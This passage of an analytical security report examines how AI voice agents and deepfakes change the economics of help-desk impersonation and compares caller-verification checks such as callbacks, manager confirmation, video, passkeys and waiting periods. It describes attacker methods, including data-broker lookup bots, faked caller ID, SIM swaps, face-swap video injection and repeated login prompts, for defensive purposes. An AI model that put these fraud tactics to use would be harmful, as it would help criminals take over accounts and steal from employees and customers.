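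Repeated calls can get past a rule that staff usually follow, but not one that they cannot waive. If the computer system will not reset a login without a particular proof, a caller who lacks it has no chance of success on the first call or the fiftieth, however tired the agent is and however good the story. If a supervisor can override the system for an important employee, the chance is no longer zero, and an attacker with unlimited cheap calls will eventually find a lenient supervisor. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker who has obtained the proof or bribed someone to change the record directly.

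### What cheap calls don't provide

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out much of the theory behind these limits before today's language models existed. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Spam is scalable because sending twice as many emails costs hardly any more. Attacks that need work on each target are non-scalable, and Herley includes among them labour-intensive deception and research into the answers to a person's security questions.

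Voice agents let attackers make many more calls, but the research before a call is harder to automate for some targets than for others. Phone-phishing gangs already had fast access to consumers' data by January 2025, when KrebsOnSecurity described tools called "autodoxers". One was a Telegram bot that used hacked accounts at data brokers to retrieve a person's full Social Security number, address history, employer and relatives. Corporate help desks, however, may ask for a staff number or a laptop's serial number, which a data broker is unlikely to have. To get these, an attacker may first have to break into the company's systems or deceive an employee.

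Attackers must also find people worth impersonating. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs victims of well above average value and must be able to recognise them. Such victims are rare because wealth is very concentrated, and Herley estimates that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

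*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* quantifies this problem. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is viable, meaning that they would fall for the attack and repay its cost, and that the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then pick targets by a visible feature that is 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. Cheaper attempts lower this ratio. With the full costs in the earlier table, an attacker would need a feature about 600 times as common when using a hired caller and about 100 times as common when using a voice agent. If the $1 call were the only cost, an attacker using a voice agent could choose targets at random.

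Some signs of a target's value are easy to collect automatically. The autodoxers checked which email addresses had accounts at a cryptocurrency exchange, and some looked up the price of each target's home and sorted the list wealthiest first. This worked without a language model. A model might do better at judging the value of company staff, which depends on what their login gives access to and who reports to whom.

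An attacker who gets into an account still has to get money out of it. In the gang that KrebsOnSecurity described, a specialist called the "drainer" did this, while one person spoke to the victim and another ran the fake website. A group using the same tools got into the email of the billionaire Mark Cuban and stole about $43,000. Cuban had kept the recovery phrases for two little-used cryptocurrency accounts in his inbox and had moved most of his holdings elsewhere. In a company, the intruder has to find valuable data and copy it before anyone notices, which takes different skills from a phone call. AI is probably more help here than on the phone, since Rapid7 reports that models can summarise large sets of stolen documents and pick out what is worth selling or using for extortion.

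Money stolen by bank transfer is hard to keep because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank can't recall. Herley estimates that each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits how many stolen passwords a gang can use. Carter's case may be an example, since his accomplices seem to have kept only a fraction of what they tried to steal. Cryptocurrency has weakened this limit because nobody can simply reverse a payment. AI may weaken it further by helping criminals open accounts for laundering money. Rapid7 found advertisements for fake faces, voices and documents meant to get past the identity checks for new accounts.

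Partners also cost attackers money. Phone-phishing crews agree in advance who gets a fee per call and who gets a percentage. The owner of the fake website in KrebsOnSecurity's account took 10%, the same share that ATHR's sellers ask for. The crews often break up within weeks because someone steals the proceeds. Replacing callers with a voice agent removes people who could steal the money or testify in court, and to some criminals this may be worth more than the saving on callers' fees.

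### Fifty targets or a thousand

People who deal with these attacks disagree about how much the scale of the attacks has changed. In CyberScoop's *The phone call is the new phishing email*, Kutscher of Mandiant says live deception takes a lot of time and skill, especially when the attacker calls a help desk, so criminals do it only when they expect a large return. Vinod Paul, who sells security services to hedge funds, told Bloomberg in August 2026 that AI tools had made attacks so much cheaper that criminals who once managed 50 targets could now try 1,000.

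Paul gave no data, but his number is plausible as a count of attempts. If each target requires $50 of research and a $750 caller, 50 targets cost $40,000. If the call costs $1 instead, the same budget covers 784 targets. Software also isn't limited by a caller's working hours, whereas even Naskovets managed only about 30 calls on a busy day.

A twentyfold rise in attempts, from 50 to 1,000, would produce a much smaller rise in stolen money, because a sensible attacker starts with the targets that offer the most for the least effort. If the other 950 targets are worth an average of $3,000 and 1% of the attempts succeed, each attempt brings in $30 on average and costs $51. The attacker could afford to call all 1,000 but would make more money by stopping early. Research would have to cost less than $29 per target for the other 950 to be worth trying.

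The two men may also be describing different periods and different callers. Kutscher spoke in March 2026 about the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, when skilled people seem to have made most of the calls. His reasoning follows from the break-even formula, but his conclusion depends on c staying high. If voice agents become good enough to get past help desks, attackers won't need a large payoff from each success, and smaller companies and ordinary bank customers will become more attractive targets.

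Phishing emails cost almost nothing to send, yet their share of the intrusions Mandiant investigated fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Herley had pointed out that scalable attacks attract more defences because they reach so many people and are therefore easy to notice. A thousand automated calls with similar stories would give carriers and security companies a pattern to recognise, although phone lines have fewer filters than email.

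Paul's claim is easier to test than Kutscher's, because a large rise in attempts should produce many more failed calls. Help desks that record failed identity checks could compare the current rate per 1,000 calls with the rate two years ago. If it has barely changed, either attackers are not making many more attempts or they are succeeding much more often. Counting the resets that the real account holders later disputed would show which.

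## Which ways of verifying a caller still work

The strength of an identity check depends on what an impostor must control to pass it. An impostor can find a birth date with a little research, but needs an employee's registered phone to approve a request on it. Generative AI makes facts easier to gather and voices and faces easier to imitate, but it doesn't give an attacker control of a device or phone line. Checks based on devices and phone numbers fail in other ways, and a single theft can defeat several of them at once. Researchers have tested few of these checks at working help desks, so the argument for most of them is based on how they work and on the attacks that have beaten them.

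### Facts, caller ID and familiar voices

Knowledge questions have the worst record. Amft and colleagues note that critics were already attacking them in 2008, and fraudulent callers still passed them about half the time at the financial institutions Pindrop studied. Google Cloud describes callers who gave help desks the usernames, employee numbers and personal details that staff asked for. These callers often asked the agent to repeat a question and then paused for a long time, probably to look through their notes. A language model listening to the call could find the answer faster, so agents can't rely on hearing a pause.

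The questions a help desk can ask depend on what the organisation collected when the account was opened. In *Domijn*, van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026) studied ten companies that sell internet domain names, most of them Dutch. Someone who takes over a company's domain can redirect its website and email. Nine of the sellers collected only a name, an email address, a phone number and a postal address, and eight showed the customer's email address in a public register. Van Hove and colleagues judged the sellers' security relatively effective overall, but a determined stranger could answer almost any question based on so few records.

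Andy Swift of the security company Six Degrees told O'Flaherty that firms could give each employee a personal passcode or set of questions. A random passcode is much better than a staff number, because it won't appear in an old data breach at another company. But employees may forget the passcode too, since people often call a help desk because they have forgotten a password.

Caller ID does almost nothing to verify a caller. Attackers can make a false number appear on the agent's screen without any AI, and testers at Mandiant and NCC Group did so. Recognising a voice is little better, since listeners mistake many synthetic voices for real ones and agents at a large help desk don't know the callers.

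### Codes and callbacks

An impostor can pass a one-time code check only by controlling the number or inbox on file, or by persuading the account holder to read the code out. A callback is somewhat harder to beat, because the real account holder answers the phone and can say they made no request. But an attacker can prepare for this by calling the account holder first, posing as IT support and telling them to expect a call.

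Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) tells help desks always to call back on a known number before resetting a caller's password. Nobody seems to have measured how many impostors this stops, but the reasoning is strong because the agent doesn't have to judge the caller's voice or story. Even a perfect imitation of an employee fails if the return call reaches the real employee.

A SIM swap defeats both texted codes and callbacks, because the texts and calls go to the attacker. A help desk that texts a code and then calls the same number has made only one check. It would do better to pair the callback with something that doesn't depend on the phone number, such as a printed recovery code.

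The number on file can also be wrong. Clorox says its help desk replaced an employee's number with the attacker's, so a later callback would have reached the attacker. A desk can guard against this by not relying on any number changed in the past few weeks.

Callbacks are least useful when the caller says the phone is lost or broken. This is often true, but the hospital attackers said it too. The desk's security then depends on which check it uses next.

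### A manager's confirmation

An employee's manager may know whether the employee is travelling, has a new phone or is sitting at the next desk. Mandiant recommends that the help desk get the manager's approval through a separate channel before a reset. The help desk has to look up the manager's number in the company's own directory, because an accomplice could answer a number supplied by the caller and approve the reset.

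A cloned voice can still fool the real manager, as it fooled the security administrator in Mandiant's authorised test. A manager who rings the employee on a known number, or asks about something they did together last week, has much better grounds for approving the request than one who only listens to the caller on a three-way call.

Amft and colleagues cite a 2009 laboratory study of account recovery with help from trusted people. In NIST's version, the account holder names the trusted contacts in advance, so an impostor can't choose who vouches for him. He can still try to talk a contact into passing on the code.

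### Live video and selfie checks

Mandiant recommends a live video call in which the employee holds a government identity document beside their face. The agent compares the face with the photo and checks the name against the company's records. Mandiant describes this as a temporary measure for periods of heightened risk, and it may not work for much longer. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) describes the face swaps of 2019 as blurry and flickering, and current ones as nearly flawless.

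Attackers can also swap faces during a live call. They can do this with a single public photo and an ordinary gaming graphics card, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026). The software feeds the altered picture into the call as if it came from a webcam. The researchers tested two such programs in 72 attack sessions, alongside 36 genuine ones, and asked the person on camera to make random movements. Movement can expose flaws that don't show when the face is still, such as a blurred edge when the head turns.

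The movements helped the detection software. It gave a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine session about 88% of the time when people held still, and about 99% of the time when the scores were averaged over all the movements. However, waving a hand across the face is a poor test on its own, because asking people to cover part of the face made detection worse against one program, which could leave a hand in front of the face unaltered.

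The complete system let through 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. These figures come from only six volunteers, and software judged the sessions. Firc and colleagues didn't test help-desk agents, who might miss flaws that the detector caught. None of the sessions included an identity document.

The document is another weakness, because the caller supplies it. An agent can't feel the card or tilt it properly to see the hologram, and NIST lists AI-generated documents among the forgeries that attackers may use. A better check, which Steve Sandford of CyXcel recommended to O'Flaherty, is to compare the caller with a photo the employer already holds. This would catch an impostor who shows his own face on a forged card, as Eric Council did at the AT&T store, but not one who swaps in the employee's face.

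SiliconANGLE's *Deepfakes and malware* (2026) reports similar advice from Tom Cross of GetReal Security, who would also forbid blurred and virtual backgrounds because they make it easy to hide flaws around the head. But another speaker at the same conference used a phone camera to show himself live with someone else's face and body, so a clear background is only weak evidence that a caller is genuine.

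In a selfie check, software rather than an agent compares the caller's face with a document or stored photo. An attacker can hold a picture or mask up to the camera, or bypass the camera and inject a false video stream. iProov (2025), a company that sells face checks, says NIST's new guidelines require organisations to look for both AI-generated media and injected video in some remote checks. Software can inspect the camera feed in ways an agent can't, but it has to be updated to detect new face-swap programs.

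### Devices, offices, delays and second approvals

An employee who has forgotten a password but still has a registered phone can use the phone to approve the reset. NIST doesn't count this as account recovery because the employee can still log in by another method. A cloned voice doesn't unlock the phone, but an attacker can still get the employee to approve a login. According to the FBI and CISA, members of Scattered Spider have sent employees repeated login prompts until they pressed "Accept". Asking the employee to enter a number shown on another screen makes accidental approval harder, but in the test TechTarget described, a caller posing as IT talked an employee through that step.

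A spare passkey on a second device is better still, because its owner may not need the help desk. NIST says organisations should encourage people to keep at least two separate ways of logging in. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) explains that a passkey that can't leave its device offers no easy recovery if the device is lost, while a synced passkey, which a credential manager copies to the user's other devices, makes a lockout less likely. The user may still lose all the devices or forget the credential manager's master password, and an attacker may try to take over the credential manager.

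An impostor who appears in person has to show their face and risk arrest. IDPro says in-person checks are still open to fraud but are much harder to attack at scale. Council got past one with a printed fake ID, and Kenneth Carter, the AT&T employee, took bribes that let the people paying him skip the visit. A voice agent can't do either, and impersonating 50 employees in person takes 50 visits. The check is strongest at a workplace where a colleague can recognise the person, and weakest at a shop where an assistant looks at a stranger's card for a few seconds.

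Waiting periods give the real account holder time to object if the notice goes somewhere the attacker can't intercept it. NIST requires organisations to support at least two notice addresses for each account, and recommends encouraging people to register more than one. If the recovery code went to the account's only non-postal address, the organisation must also send a letter, because an attacker who received the code would receive the notice too. The SIM-swap victims Cavaglieri interviewed all received notices but still lost their numbers, so a notice without a delay may do little to prevent the loss.

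Cross also recommends that two help-desk employees sign off on each reset. This adds little protection against a false story if the second employee just trusts a note marked "verified". It protects better against bribery, because a corrupt employee needs an accomplice.

The table compares the checks. "Reasoning" means that the support for a check comes mainly from how it works, without a test or field data on how many impostors it stops.

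| Check | What an impostor must control | Does AI make it easier? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Facts about the account holder | Yes, by speeding up research and answers | Field data, mostly unfavourable |
| Caller ID | The number displayed, which is easy to fake | No, and attackers don't need it | Authorised tests, unfavourable |
| Recognising a voice | A voice the listener accepts | Yes, directly | Experiments, unfavourable |
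| Code sent to a number on file | The number, or a holder who will read out the code | Somewhat, because voice agents can ask for codes | Field cases of both failures |
| Callback to a number on file | The number, or a holder who will say yes | Little | Reasoning; SIM-swap cases show the limit |
| Manager's confirmation | The manager's trust | Yes, if the manager relies on the voice | Reasoning and a related test |
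| Live video with an ID document | A matching face and card | Yes, directly | A small test of detection software |
| Selfie check | A face and video feed the software accepts | Yes, directly | The same small test |
| Approval from an enrolled device | The unlocked device, or a holder who will approve | Little | Reasoning; field cases of tricked users |
| Spare passkey | The device or account that holds it | Little | Reasoning |
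| Appearing in person | A convincing card, or a corrupt employee | Little | Field cases of both failures |
| Waiting period with notices | Every notice address until the wait ends | Little | Reasoning; field cases of notices alone failing |
| Approval by two employees | The agreement of both | Somewhat, if both rely on the call | Reasoning |

### Official requirements and advice

The most detailed rules are in NIST's SP 800-63B-4, which applies to US federal agencies. Temoshok and colleagues grade logins by strength. An ordinary account with two-factor login is at the middle level, and its holder can recover it in one of three ways:

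- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, such as a saved code and a code sent to a trusted contact
- one recovery code plus a login factor that still works, such as the password
- a repeat of the original identity check, if there was one

A code sent by text message or phone call expires within 10 minutes, one sent by email within 24 hours, and one posted to a mainland US address within 21 days. A trusted contact can have an extra 24 hours to pass on a code. For accounts at the highest level of both login strength and identity checking, the organisation must compare the person's fingerprint, face or other biometric with the one it recorded at a supervised in-person session.

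NIST also lets agencies use a conversation with an agent, after a risk analysis, but doesn't prescribe what the agent should ask.

British advice is much shorter. *Incidents impacting retailers*, a post by Ellison and Whitehouse that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in May 2025 after the attacks on retailers, urged organisations to review how help desks verify staff before resetting passwords, especially for accounts with elevated privileges. It didn't recommend a particular check. The post discusses attackers who call help desks to get resets, but the BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reported it as a warning about criminals who impersonate help desks, which is a threat that needs a different defence.

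The FBI, CISA and the NCSC co-wrote an advisory on Scattered Spider that recommends phishing-resistant MFA and continued staff training, and links to the NCSC's post. A help-desk manager who reads both documents will learn that the reset process needs attention, but neither sets out a procedure for verifying callers.

Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025) recommends video or in-person checks, identity documents and challenge questions, with a callback or a confirmation by company email for risky changes. In its stricter 2026 guidance, Mandiant tells desks to reject requests supported only by an employee number, a social security number or a manager's name, because the attackers already have this information from earlier breaches. If video isn't possible, the employee may have to come in.

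In June 2026 McWalters added that companies should stop judging support staff by average handle time on requests that involve identity checks, and should reward them for following the procedure instead. None of the government documents mentions this. He bases the advice on reasoning rather than a trial, but an agent who loses a bonus by making a ten-minute check has an obvious motive to skip it. He also wants companies to replace text codes and push notifications with hardware keys and passkeys that stay on one device, starting with executives.

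NIST and Mandiant disagree about text messages. NIST still allows a recovery code sent by text, although recovering an ordinary two-factor account takes more than that code. Mandiant recommends removing text messages as a login method. A company worried about SIM swaps has good reason to follow Mandiant, but a public agency whose users own only basic phones may need to keep sending codes by text.

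TechRadar's *Avoiding service desk exploitation* recommends letting employees reset their own passwords online so that nobody can manipulate the help desk, but Mandiant would restrict self-service resets during an attack and never allow them for administrators. Both can be right, because a web page that requires a passkey is safer than a help desk agent, while one that accepts a birth date and a texted code lets an attacker keep trying indefinitely without speaking to anyone.

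### Why software limits hold better than training

Training helps, but it doesn't prevent enough failures. In the ViKing experiment, a third of the participants who had received a warning and watched a video still gave information to the automated caller. *Can You Tell It's AI?* cites work by Tu and colleagues, who found that people often went along with scam calls even while expressing suspicion. It also notes that people under time pressure tend to rely on mental shortcuts instead of checking systematically.

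A written procedure has the same problem if the agent's computer will carry out a reset whether or not the agent follows it. Clorox had a procedure, and says the agents ignored it. Diallo recommends that companies set up their software so that front-line agents can't reset passwords or register login devices. The agents could issue only a temporary access code, after verifying the caller. The code expires, works only for certain groups of employees, and can require another login factor or a particular device. Administrators aren't in those groups, so a front-line agent can't issue a code for their accounts, however persuasive the caller is.

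This limits the damage from a mistake, but the agent still decides whether the caller passed. A hurried agent can tick a box marked "identity verified" without checking. A stronger system creates the recovery codes itself, sends them to addresses already on file and unlocks the next step only when someone enters them correctly. The agent can explain the process but can't skip steps, so an attacker gains nothing by calling repeatedly.

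Someone must still be able to change the rules and the addresses on file, and attackers will look for that person. Diallo therefore recommends that two people approve any grant of temporary administrator powers. Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that get through. Mandiant suggests investigating when the same phone number or login device appears on several employees' accounts, because one attacker may have registered it on all of them.

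No published trial compares software limits with training. The argument for software limits is that they still apply when an agent is tired or wants to please a caller, and that they are easy to test by having an agent attempt a forbidden reset. Training is still useful for work that software can't do, such as reporting strange calls and helping upset employees through a slow procedure.

### An employee who has lost both phone and laptop

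Suppose Marta, who works in finance for a British company, is in Madrid when a thief takes the bag with her phone and laptop. Months ago, she printed a recovery code, which is in her suitcase, and named her manager as a trusted contact. Her employer also has her personal email address and mobile number for sending notices. The details are invented, but the procedure follows NIST's rule for an ordinary two-factor account.

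At 9:00 Marta calls the help desk from her hotel. The agent suspends both devices and ends their login sessions. The agent needs little proof to do this, because the real Marta would lose a morning if the report were false, while a thief with a working laptop could do far more harm. NIST makes a similar judgement and asks for only one login factor, such as a password, to report a loss.

The system then sends notices to all her addresses, with instructions for stopping the recovery. The agent doesn't call her mobile, since the thief might answer, and doesn't accept the hotel's number as proof, because the caller supplied it.

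At 9:15 the system sends a recovery code to the address Marta registered for her manager. The manager looks up the hotel's number, asks reception for Marta's room and talks to her about a meeting they had on Friday before giving her the code. Marta borrows a colleague's phone, opens the company's recovery page and enters the manager's code and the printed one, so the agent never sees either.

The system now gives her a temporary login that lasts until the evening. It opens her email and calendar in a web browser but doesn't allow downloads or access to payroll. Mandiant recommends similar limits for devices that a company doesn't manage. The next day, she collects a new laptop from the Madrid office, where a colleague recognises her, and registers a new passkey on it. She also gets a new printed code, since the old one no longer works. The company blocks changes to her salary account for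 a week, because the payroll attackers Diallo described mainly aimed to divert salaries.

If the thief had taken the printed code too, Marta would have only the manager's code. She could still recover the account if she remembered her password, because NIST accepts one code plus a working factor. Otherwise she would have to repeat her original identity check, perhaps at the Madrid office. Mandiant's rules would be harder for her to meet in every version of this scenario, because they require a callback to a known number and the only number on file is for her stolen phone. She would need to have a second number on file or visit the office.

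If Marta were an administrator of the login system, the front-line agent could only suspend her devices. The request would go to the security team, and another administrator would take over her work. She would have to go to an office, where two employees would check her identity against the company's records and watch her register a new hardware key. If she had left a spare key in the office safe, she could use that instead. This might take two days, so the company needs enough administrators to manage without one.

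Suppose an attacker calls at 9:00 with a perfect clone of Marta's voice while she is at her desk in Britain. The agent suspends her devices. This is a nuisance, but she finds out almost immediately because her laptop stops working, and she can object by following the notice in her personal email. If she doesn't see the notice, the system sends a code to her manager, who calls the hotel and finds no guest of that name. Even if the manager takes a call from the attacker and reads out the code, the attacker still needs the printed code or Marta's password.

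A cloned voice therefore helps a thief with one step at most, and passing that step isn't enough to get in. A thief who stole her suitcase and then fooled her manager could get in, as could someone who had already changed her trusted contact. The company should treat a change of trusted contact as seriously as a password reset, notifying the old contact and waiting before it sends codes to the new one.

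### What stricter recovery costs

Careful checks take time from both the staff who run them and the people they protect. Suppose a company handles 500 recoveries a month, and a stricter procedure adds 10 minutes of help-desk work and 30 minutes of waiting to each. That adds about 83 hours a month for the help desk and 250 for other employees. At $40 an hour, the total is roughly $160,000 a year. Clorox put its repairs alone at $49 million. For a company facing a loss of that size, the procedure would pay for itself if it prevented one such attack about every 300 years. A company can easily justify the expense, but the manager who pays for the help desk sees it every month and may never know whether it prevented an attack.

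Strict checks also turn genuine people away. If a video check rejected 11% of them, as the system tested by Firc and colleagues did, about 55 of the 500 employees would need another way to prove who they are each month. Some would be locked out for hours, and a nurse or an engineer on call may not be able to wait.

In-person checks are the most expensive way to verify a caller. London's transport authority, TfL, used them for its whole workforce after an attack in September 2024. It noticed suspicious activity on September 1 and announced an identity check for all staff on September 12 (TfL, 2024). Tech Monitor's *TfL directs 30000 employees to verify identities and reset passwords* reports that TfL reset every employee's account and restored access only after an in-person check. Cyber Daily's *TfL issues in-person password resets for its 30k staff* (2024) reports that each employee had to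 attend an individual appointment. At ten minutes each, 30,000 checks would take 5,000 hours, not counting travel. TfL also said its security measures would delay the introduction of contactless payment at 47 stations. This was an emergency, and an ordinary company would check only the few employees who need account recovery on a given day.

Customers are harder to verify than employees, because a bank or carrier can't issue them all with laptops or ask their managers to identify them. Some don't have a passport or driving licence, or have one in a former name. Others don't own a smartphone, live hours from the nearest branch or can't hold a card up to a camera because of a disability. A bank that accepts only a selfie and a passport excludes many of these legitimate customers.

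These customers need another route, but it can't be easier to pass, because an attacker can also claim to have no passport. A code sent by post, combined with one sent to a trusted contact, would work for someone with neither a smartphone nor identity documents. This is slow, and it fails if the customer has recently moved. The bank could make the wait less disruptive by allowing ordinary bill payments and blocking only new payees and changes of address until the letter arrives.
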